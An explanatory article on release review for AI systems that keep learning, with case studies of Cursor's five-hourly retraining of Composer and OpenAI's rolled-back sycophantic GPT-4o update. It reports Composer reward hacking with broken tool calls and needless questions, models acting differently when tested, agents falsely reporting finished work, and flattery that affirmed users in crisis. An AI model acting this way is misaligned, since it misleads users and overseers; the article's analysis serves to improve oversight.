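# Ethics and safety review in the release cycles of AI systems that keep learning

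## How AI systems keep learning after release, and what a release review checks

Continual learning is change in an AI system's behaviour after release that comes from what the system encounters in use. A release review is the testing and decision-making that takes place before a system, or a new version of it, reaches users. A review describes the system as it was when tested, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Reviews therefore have to be repeated, and developers, regulators and researchers disagree widely about how often to repeat them, who should conduct them and what trade-offs to accept.

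### Weights, training and checkpoints

Most modern AI rests on neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes. Because the resulting behaviour is spread across the weights rather than written down as instructions, a developer who changes the weights has to test the model to find out what else has changed.

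Developers train large general-purpose models in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then adapts it for particular purposes, often through reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal, a number rating each output, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specification. During training they save checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment, which they can test, release or restore later.

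A release gives users access to a checkpoint, usually as part of a larger product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. In most such products the model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change between releases, but the rest of the product can still change.

Developers have two reasons to keep weights fixed. If a model updated on every piece of user feedback, hostile users could teach it to be abusive. And a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this failure, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*. Developers work around forgetting by mixing old data with new, or by training small extra layers of weights on top of a frozen base.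 Neither method rules out a regression, which is an update that does worse than the previous version on something that matters. Regression testing checks for this by rerunning the old tests on the new version.

### Four levels of learning

In May 2026 Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sorted AI systems by where the learning happens. Their scheme has a baseline and three levels above it:

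- Frozen: the system treats every query independently, and the same query draws on the same range of answers for every user on every day.
- Learning within a session: earlier turns of a conversation stay in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and shape later answers. The effect ends with the session.
- Learning through a stored memory: the system writes notes, files or documents to an external store and reads them in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
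- Learning through changed weights: experience in use alters the model's own parameters, and the alteration lasts.

After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*), which includes its memories, its weights and anything else it carries forward. It answers an input *x* by sampling from the probability distribution *p*( · | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, *z*(0,0), so a test before release samples the same distribution that users will meet. At every other level, the state changes, so the test covers only the starting state.

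"Frozen" has a stricter meaning in this scheme than in ordinary use, where a chatbot built on a frozen model still learns within a session and often through a memory. Both kinds of learning are now routine. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. It is less certain how much this learning helps. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on sequences of expert-checked tasks, using a measure designed to separate what a system had learned during the tasks from what it could already do. The systems often overfitted to what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Those with dedicated memory software did worse than those that kept earlier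 material in context. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a system is improving because it changes in use.

Learning through weight updates is still uncommon in large general-purpose models but more common in narrower products. Social media feeds have long adapted to their users in real time. In June 2026 the company MVTec added continual learning to its industrial image-recognition software so that manufacturers could adapt it to changing production conditions (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026). The coding company Cursor retrains a model on its users' interactions every few hours. Investors expect more of this, and in November *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) covered one such investment. Gradient Flow guesses in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that routine weight updates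 will first become established in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback, and only once teams have good ways to handle privacy, deliberate data poisoning, regression testing and rollback.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from their definition the common practice of collecting feedback for, say, six months, then training a new version and shipping it. They count this as a release because the system did not adapt by itself. The distinction is reasonable for a company that ships twice a year, but less so when retraining happens several times a day. In either case, users end up with a model that earlier users helped to shape.

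### Why a test result expires

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford described the problem for reviewers in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). An outside evaluator, such as a government institute that checks for dangerous capabilities, tests a model and writes a report. The report is informative because users get the same model that was tested. If the weights keep changing, users get a series of different models, and the report covers only the first.

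Barez's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weak points. Many of them are telling the truth. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, the model learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of interactions it refuses less. This happens without anyone attacking the model or deciding to relax the rule. Conversations with real security researchers may also have taught it more about exploiting vulnerabilities, making it more capable even as its refusals weaken.

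A neural network's refusals depend on the same weights as its other skills, so further learning can overwrite them too. Barez treats memory as a lesser problem because a developer can delete a harmful stored document, whereas no one has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, later took a broader view that included memory and context. They point out that long conversations already weaken current models' safeguards enough for users to get past refusals. Developers also have to identify a harmful document before they can delete it.

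CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez does not measure how fast refusals would erode in a real product. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary retraining. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small and harmless case. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal for that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. A reward meant for one setting had changed behaviour in others, and Barez's argument depends on this kind of spread. The case does not show that refusals would change in the same way, or as easily.

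People usually reply to Barez that most large models do not learn this way. Their developers update them in discrete versions, collecting feedback, training and testing each version before releasing it. Each version's test results replace those of the last. Barez concedes this, and thought in January 2026 that continual learning in frontier models was still fairly far off by the field's standards. According to an early 2026 article on Lawfare, a law and security site, computer scientists had not yet made the technique robust enough for large language models.

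The reply is correct only if three conditions hold. First, retesting must take less time than the gap between versions, which at Cursor is a few hours. Second, there must be a single model to retest. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a full test after every step infeasible when each user's copy learns separately. Third, the tests must cover the behavior that changes. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT also rose by 175%, but no test score fell to reveal it, and the habit returned more strongly in later versions. This happened even though each version was a discrete release that OpenAI could test.

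### Safety evaluation and ethics review

A safety evaluation tests whether a system can cause harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon, and whether it fails, such as on unusual inputs. An ethics review checks whether the system is acceptable when it works as intended. This includes whether its purpose is proper, whether its makers have a right to the data they use, how it treats different groups of people, and how it influences its users.

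Companies often don't separate ethics review from safety review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* puts "Ethics and Content Safety" under a single heading. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) separates them more clearly, describing how staff stress-test models against the company's policies and how expert reviewers check launches against standards that follow its AI Principles.

Restaurant recommendations show why it is worth separating ethics review from safety review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which models under-represented disadvantaged areas in their recommendations, so someone asking where to eat might never hear of restaurants in poorer districts. An assistant with this bias could easily pass a safety evaluation, because the restaurants exist, the addresses are right, and nobody can use the answer to hurt anyone. An ethics reviewer would still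 object that the assistant steers customers away from poor neighbourhoods, which counting false or dangerous answers would not reveal. Continual learning can reinforce the bias. If the assistant updates on the suggestions that users accept, it gets no positive feedback on restaurants it never suggests.

Learning from use also reopens questions that a reviewer may have settled at launch. Conversations become training material, and ethics reviewers need to consider whether users agreed to that, even if every test score improves.

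### Gates, triggers and responses

A release gate keeps an update from users until it passes stated tests or a named person or body approves it. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases. Some tests are launch-blocking, which means a single failure stops the release. Others only inform the people who decide, who may weigh a bad result against several good ones.

Researchers disagree about whether updates to a learning system should have to pass a check before deployment. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied systems, recommends that developers update the model offline, test it on old and new tasks together and for compliance with safety constraints, and deploy it only if it meets conditions set in advance. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, prefers a learner that decides when and how to update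 without human intervention. That design may adapt faster, but it gives reviewers no opportunity to reject an update.

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a new review, retraining, a return to an earlier version or a change of rules. Many triggers respond to drift, which is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in its own behaviour, that makes earlier test results less informative. A trigger could be a fall in accuracy below a fixed level or a calendar date. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a technical guide, advises developers to separate triggers from permission to train. This is sensible because a sign that conditions have changed does not establish that the new data are fit to learn from. The goblins were discovered without a trigger set in advance. A safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include the word in a check they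 were already making.

When a review does turn up something bad, the developer has four possible responses:

- Retrain the model under the existing rules, with new or corrected data. This is usually slow, and the result needs a review of its own.
- Roll back, returning users to an earlier checkpoint. This can be quick if the developer has kept one, but it also discards whatever the system had usefully learned since. In a system with a memory, the stored notes may have to go back too.
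- Change a rule: what the system is told, rewarded for or allowed to do, or the criteria for releasing it.
- Restrict use, by limiting who may use the system, where or for what. Google expands its products in phases across languages and regions and applies stricter protections to users under 18.

OpenAI tried to curb its models' habit of mentioning goblins without a rollback. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users switch the instruction off.

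Four questions make it possible to compare a medical classifier updated once a year with a coding model updated several times a day:

1. Where in the cycle does the review sit?
2. Who conducts it?
3. What triggers retraining or a change of rules?
4. What does the review cost in speed and money?

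## Cursor: a coding model retrained and tested every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and change software. Two of its own models, Tab and Composer, have learned from the people who use them. Tab predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that takes a request in plain language, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor took a method it first used on Tab and applied it to Composer. In real-time reinforcement learning (RL), the rewards come from live use instead of simulated tasks. The method let Cursor ship an improved Composer as often as every five hours, while most developers of large language models release a new version every few months.

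### The five-hour cycle

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions.
3. Data pipelines turn the responses into reward signals.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
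5. Cursor runs the updated model through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

The tests in step 5 determine whether a new model is released. Jackson and colleagues publish no pass mark for them and name nobody who signs off, so the release decision appears to be largely automated. Outsiders know even less about step 3. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to describe the reward signal, saying only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output.

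Delivering new weights takes up little of the five hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the models during Composer's training, said in the same interview that his company sends only the weights that have changed. Sending them usually takes less than a minute, plus a pause of perhaps 30 seconds to swap them in. He was describing simulated training, but Cassano said the live loop uses the same technology. A rollback could presumably be as quick, though Jackson and colleagues do not describe one.

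### Why a slow gate harms the learning

Cursor's method needs data from the model it is training, and the reason is mathematical. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it for Tab. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of taking action *a* in situation *s*. For Tab, the situation is the state of the user's code and the action is a suggestion, or no suggestion. Training tries to raise the average reward *J*, and a result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the weights θ:

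∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*,*a*) · ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) ]

Here *R* is the reward, and E is the average over actions the current model takes. After an update, the recorded actions come from the previous model, so the formula no longer holds for them. Cursor therefore has to deploy the new model to users to collect fresh data, called on-policy data. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour round covered about 33 million.

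Suppose a reviewer needs two days to approve each Composer update, and users stay on the old checkpoint in the meantime. Cursor could stop training until the approval arrives, but it would then make one update in the time it now takes to make nine or ten. It could instead keep training the unapproved version on data from the old one. Jackson and colleagues warn that training this way is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it does any good, so a slow review can make the model worse as well as delay it.

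Cursor relaxed this requirement when it trained Composer 2 on simulated tasks, allowing data from slightly older versions of the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several techniques for limiting the problems this causes, such as updating a model's weights in the middle of a task. Cassano describes the live loop, by contrast, as fully on-policy, with processors idle for long periods.

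He also expects the cycle to get longer. When he spoke, Cursor was shortening it to make training more stable. But agents are taking on longer tasks, and Cursor cannot score a task until the user has seen the result. In March, most users responded within an hour of a suggested edit. If an agent works alone for several hours, the feedback takes at least that long, and a review of fixed length would take up a smaller share of the cycle.

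### How a reward rule sets behaviour

Tab should stay silent when it has little chance of guessing right, because bad suggestions distract people. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain show how a reward can teach this. Give the model 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

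0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that level and withhold the rest, although nobody has programmed the threshold into it.

More generally, with a reward *A* for acceptance and a penalty *B* for rejection, the threshold is *B*/(*A* + *B*). The table applies this to a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance. The row with the 25% threshold is Cursor's example, and the other rows vary the reward or penalty.

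| Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Threshold | Expected reward at 40% | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 10% | +0.30 | Shows it |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% | +0.15 | Shows it |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 50% | −0.10 | Shows nothing |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 75% | −0.35 | Shows nothing |

Changing two numbers in the reward can turn a talkative assistant into a quiet one, even with the same users and training algorithm, so a change to the reward deserves its own review. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to other places in the code.

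In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, instead used a small separate model to score each suggestion on 11 features, and hid those that scored below 15%. A reviewer can read a threshold like that and change it immediately. Tab's threshold exists only in its weights, so Cursor has to test the model to find out what threshold it has learned, and train it further to change that threshold.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so they got about as much use out of Tab as before, with fewer interruptions.

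For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old. With the new version, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3% less time for a response. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, though at Cursor's volume even small differences may well be real.

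An A/B test is also an experiment on people who are trying to work. Dzhulgakov said the minimum bar is much higher for live training than for simulation, where a bad attempt wastes only computing time. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first, and starts live training only once the model is good enough that people want to use it.

### Two rewards that Composer gamed

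A model is reward hacking when it earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. For example, it might split code into needlessly small functions to score well on a measure of complexity. Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a greater risk in live training, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data, converts it into signals or computes the reward. They describe two cases.

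One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or work in a terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. A broken call was in effect worth zero, which is better than an expected loss. Tab's option of showing nothing is also worth zero, but Cursor intended that. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed it.

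The other was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, and modified the reward function.

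Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would not have been enough in either case. The model would have gone back to editing, but the same reward would have trained it to ask questions again, and more data collected under the old rule would have strengthened the habit. OpenAI likewise had to remove a reward signal to fix its goblin problem. Cursor's short cycle does speed up the repair, because a corrected reward can start to change the model's behaviour within hours.

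Monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues do not say the release gate helped. A gate that compares each update with the previous version can easily miss a gradual change. For example, if every update lowered the editing rate by 0.5%, the drop would be too small to detect without a very large number of test prompts. After 30 days of five-hour cycles, or 144 updates, the rate would have halved, even though every update could have passed the gate.

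### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more trouble getting away with cheating in live training than in a simulation. Cheating in a simulation earns the model a higher score, but live users need working software and will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

Composer 2.5, a later version, offers some support for this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and trained the model to rebuild it. In one task, the model worked out a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools, and no user was involved. The first is cheating only because the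 task was artificial. A programmer who had really lost a function would probably be glad to recover it from a cache. Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it, a problem that training on real use avoids.

Composer's two live cases suggest the opposite. Users presumably saw the broken tool calls, but their annoyance could not affect the training because Cursor was discarding those examples. Users who got a needless question instead of an edit may have been annoyed too, but the reward did not penalise Composer for asking. Jackson and colleagues say their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, but reward hacking happens where it fails to do so.

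Even a reward that captured users' wishes perfectly would miss harms they do not notice. If an edit introduces a security hole that goes undiscovered for a year, it counts all that time as an edit that stayed in the codebase. An agent may also report work that it has not done. A user who does not check will be satisfied with the false report, and a reward based on satisfaction will reinforce it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4.5 together with Cursor. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes an internal test that compares an agent's claims with the final state of the files. In that test, 84% of Grok 4.5's reports were fully true, against 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2.

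Users may also not mind harm to other people. A person who asks for malware is pleased to get it, and a company's programmers may happily keep code that collects more customer data than its customers realise. User feedback will not correct these cases, and a reward based on approval may encourage them, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT. Cursor's argument is strongest for code that breaks soon and where the person who asked for it can see the failure.

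Cursor plans to learn from longer tasks, where the user judges a complete result instead of a single edit. This should catch more of the faults that take a few hours to appear, but it will still miss a security hole that surfaces after a year.

### What the gate tests

CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. In the version used for Composer 2, the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter. In one example, the model gets a terse complaint about an error message and has to use the source code and logs to trace the error to a bug in a build tool. Composer 2 scored 61.3%, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor also records the time, cost and number of tokens that each task takes.

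Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, whether it follows instructions, whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question, and how good its code and comments are. Jackson and colleagues name only CursorBench, so it is unclear which of these tests every five-hour update has to pass.

All of this review concerns performance and user experience. Neither the March account nor the evaluations in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* include a separate safety or ethics review, such as a test of whether the model helps with malware. Cursor may run checks that it has not published. The report describes controls on internet access in the simulated environments, but these limit how the model can affect the outside world during training and do not test its behavior after release.

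According to a note to the report's results table, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks with GPT-5.4 and three with GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each refusal as zero. That is reasonable for measuring how many tasks a model completes. But if a gate consists only of such tests, refusing can lower a model's score but never raise it. An update that had weakened refusals, as in Barez's CodeBot example, would pass and might look like an improvement.

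Cursor tries to make its tests realistic by running them on a fixed copy of the software that users have, which should make it harder for a model to behave differently when tested. It repeats the tasks several times to reduce random variation. Testing takes computing capacity because, for each checkpoint it evaluates, Cursor moves processors to a separate deployment and copies the weights there, often across regions.

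### Later models and outside audits

*Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions neither a safety review nor real-time RL, but it does describe a way to correct one behaviour without rewriting the reward for the whole task. When the model makes a mistake in the middle of a long task, such as calling a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint.

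In August 2026, Cursor passed an outside review for AIUC-1 certification. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the audit firm Schellman examined Cursor's controls and that evaluators tested its agents in several thousand scenarios, covering insecure code, exposed secrets and destructive actions such as deleting data. To keep the certificate, Cursor must repeat the tests at least every quarter and undergo a full audit every year. By the end of August, it also listed certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

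If a model is updated every five hours, more than 400 versions could reach users between two quarterly tests. Cursor's software checks risky commands before they run, and changing the model's weights does not alter that check. But any update could change the model's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests or write secure code, and quarterly tests are far too infrequent to track those changes.

Cursor's newer models have had broader safety testing but seem to follow an ordinary release cycle. Grok 4.5 launched on July 8, 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Forkast criticised SpaceXAI for releasing it without a model card or any safety benchmarks, but noted that Cursor had added its own cybersecurity safeguards. The model card, dated July 14, covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, attempts to bypass safeguards, child safety and self-harm. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026)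 is dated August 12, the day that model was released. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected several of the card's results, including those on hacking and self-harm. A model updated every five hours could have had 24 more updates in that time.

Both cards give results for the "final deployed checkpoint" unless they state otherwise, so they assume each model has one. SpaceXAI trained both models partly on anonymised data from Cursor's users, so people's work still shapes the product, but through separate releases. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had acquired it. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor's editor took the name Grok Build on November 30. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to a model card with safeguard evaluations and describes a longer training run on tasks that take many hours, but does not mention updates every few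 hours.

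## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: testers' doubts overruled by good metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Unlike Cursor's five-hourly updates, this one had gone through human review, and some reviewers had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated May 2, explains how the review worked and why the company launched the update anyway. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

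### The review as it stood

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and put it through several checks.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the launch decision | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Informed it | Generally good |
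| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Informed it | Slightly off, according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users | Could block a launch | No failure reported |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | False or misleading answers | Mainly tracked progress | Not published |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Informed it | Users liked the model |

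The tests that could block a release mostly checked whether people could get dangerous help from the model, which is a different problem from excessive praise of well-meaning users. OpenAI also tested answers on suicide and health, but does not say whether a poor result would have stopped a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

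### How separate improvements can add up to flattery

The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

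A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on user approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer leads by

(1 − *w*)(0.8 − 0.6) + *w*(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.6*w*

Suppose each of two changes moves 20% of the weight to approval. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.08, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and memory and fresher data may have affected the model in other ways. Even so, testing each change separately cannot establish that the combination is safe. OpenAI did test the combined model, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy.

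According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, employees who later examined the update explained the problem more simply, saying that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time, noting that the company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

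### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, one of the product team's main measures of success. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users.

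The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. In that case, OpenAI's formal review missed a concern its own specialists had already identified.

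Sycophancy was already a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of a few experts' impressions. It released the update and a week later called this the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who approved it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asks who approved it and what threshold the model had to meet.

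### From rollout to rollback

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday, April 25: It completed the rollout and started two days of monitoring.
- Sunday, April 27: It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message.
- Monday, April 28: It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
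- Tuesday, April 29: It published a first, shorter explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Changing the system prompt was the fastest fix because it didn't require changing the model's weights, but it was also a weak one. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In a brief, Georgetown Law collects examples of users' reports. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another said the model had insisted they were a messenger from God. Georgetown Law also asks whether OpenAI ever told the people who received such answers that it now considered those answers a safety concern.

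The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March that was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. A regression test with GG as its baseline would have had the same weakness, since it would have passed any update no more flattering than GG.

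### The new rules

In its May account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative evidence, even if A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
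- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- measure more closely whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Willison welcomed the changes. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. The first promise matters most, but OpenAI does not say whose objection counts, how strong it must be or who can overrule it.

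### What to do when testers are uneasy and the metrics are good

A reviewer can start by asking how each metric would have come out if the testers were right. If HH was a better model, users in the A/B test would probably like it. If it was a flatterer, they would probably like it too, at least for a few days. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

odds of flattery after the test = odds before × P(good result | flattery) / P(good result | no flattery)

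If a good result is 90% likely in both cases, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy either, so they gave no evidence against the testers' objection. OpenAI had only qualitative evidence about sycophancy, though it saw a conflict between strong quantitative evidence and weak qualitative evidence.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and even severe harm to all of them would barely change an average approval score.

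The reviewer's next step is to find a way to measure what made the testers uneasy. Testers can supply the conversations that bothered them, and colleagues can write similar prompts and compare the old and new models without knowing which is which. Georgetown Law points out that public datasets for measuring sycophancy already existed. A slower rollout would also have helped, since OpenAI went from first release to all users in two days.

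The objection to such a rule is that it will stop good updates. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often, because the company has not published how many earlier updates felt off to testers but turned out fine. The April warning is well known because it proved correct. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault that the other tests miss, and that testers object to 80% of those updates. The number of false alarms then depends on how often testers object to sound updates.

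| Sound updates that testers object to | Chance that an objection is right | False alarms a year, 5 updates | False alarms a year, an update every 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 0.2 | 83 |
| 20% | 17% | 1 | 333 |
| 50% | 8% | 2.4 | 832 |

At the rate ChatGPT was updated in 2025, testers who objected to a fifth of sound updates would cause about one unnecessary delay a year. If an objection has a 17% chance of being right, holding the update is worthwhile when releasing a faulty one would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. With hundreds of millions of users, a faulty release would easily do that much more harm than delaying a subtle update by a week. At Cursor's rate of updates, the same testers would raise a false alarm almost every day, and they could not test every version properly.

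The problem in the bottom row applies to slower products too, because managers will learn to ignore testers who object to half of all sound updates. Under a workable rule, an experienced tester's objection would trigger a short, fixed-length hold while staff test the specific concern. A named person would then decide whether to release the update and record the reasons. After a few years, the company would know how often its testers were right.

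### How OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy test. On conversations chosen because they might draw out a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the main model was sycophantic less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

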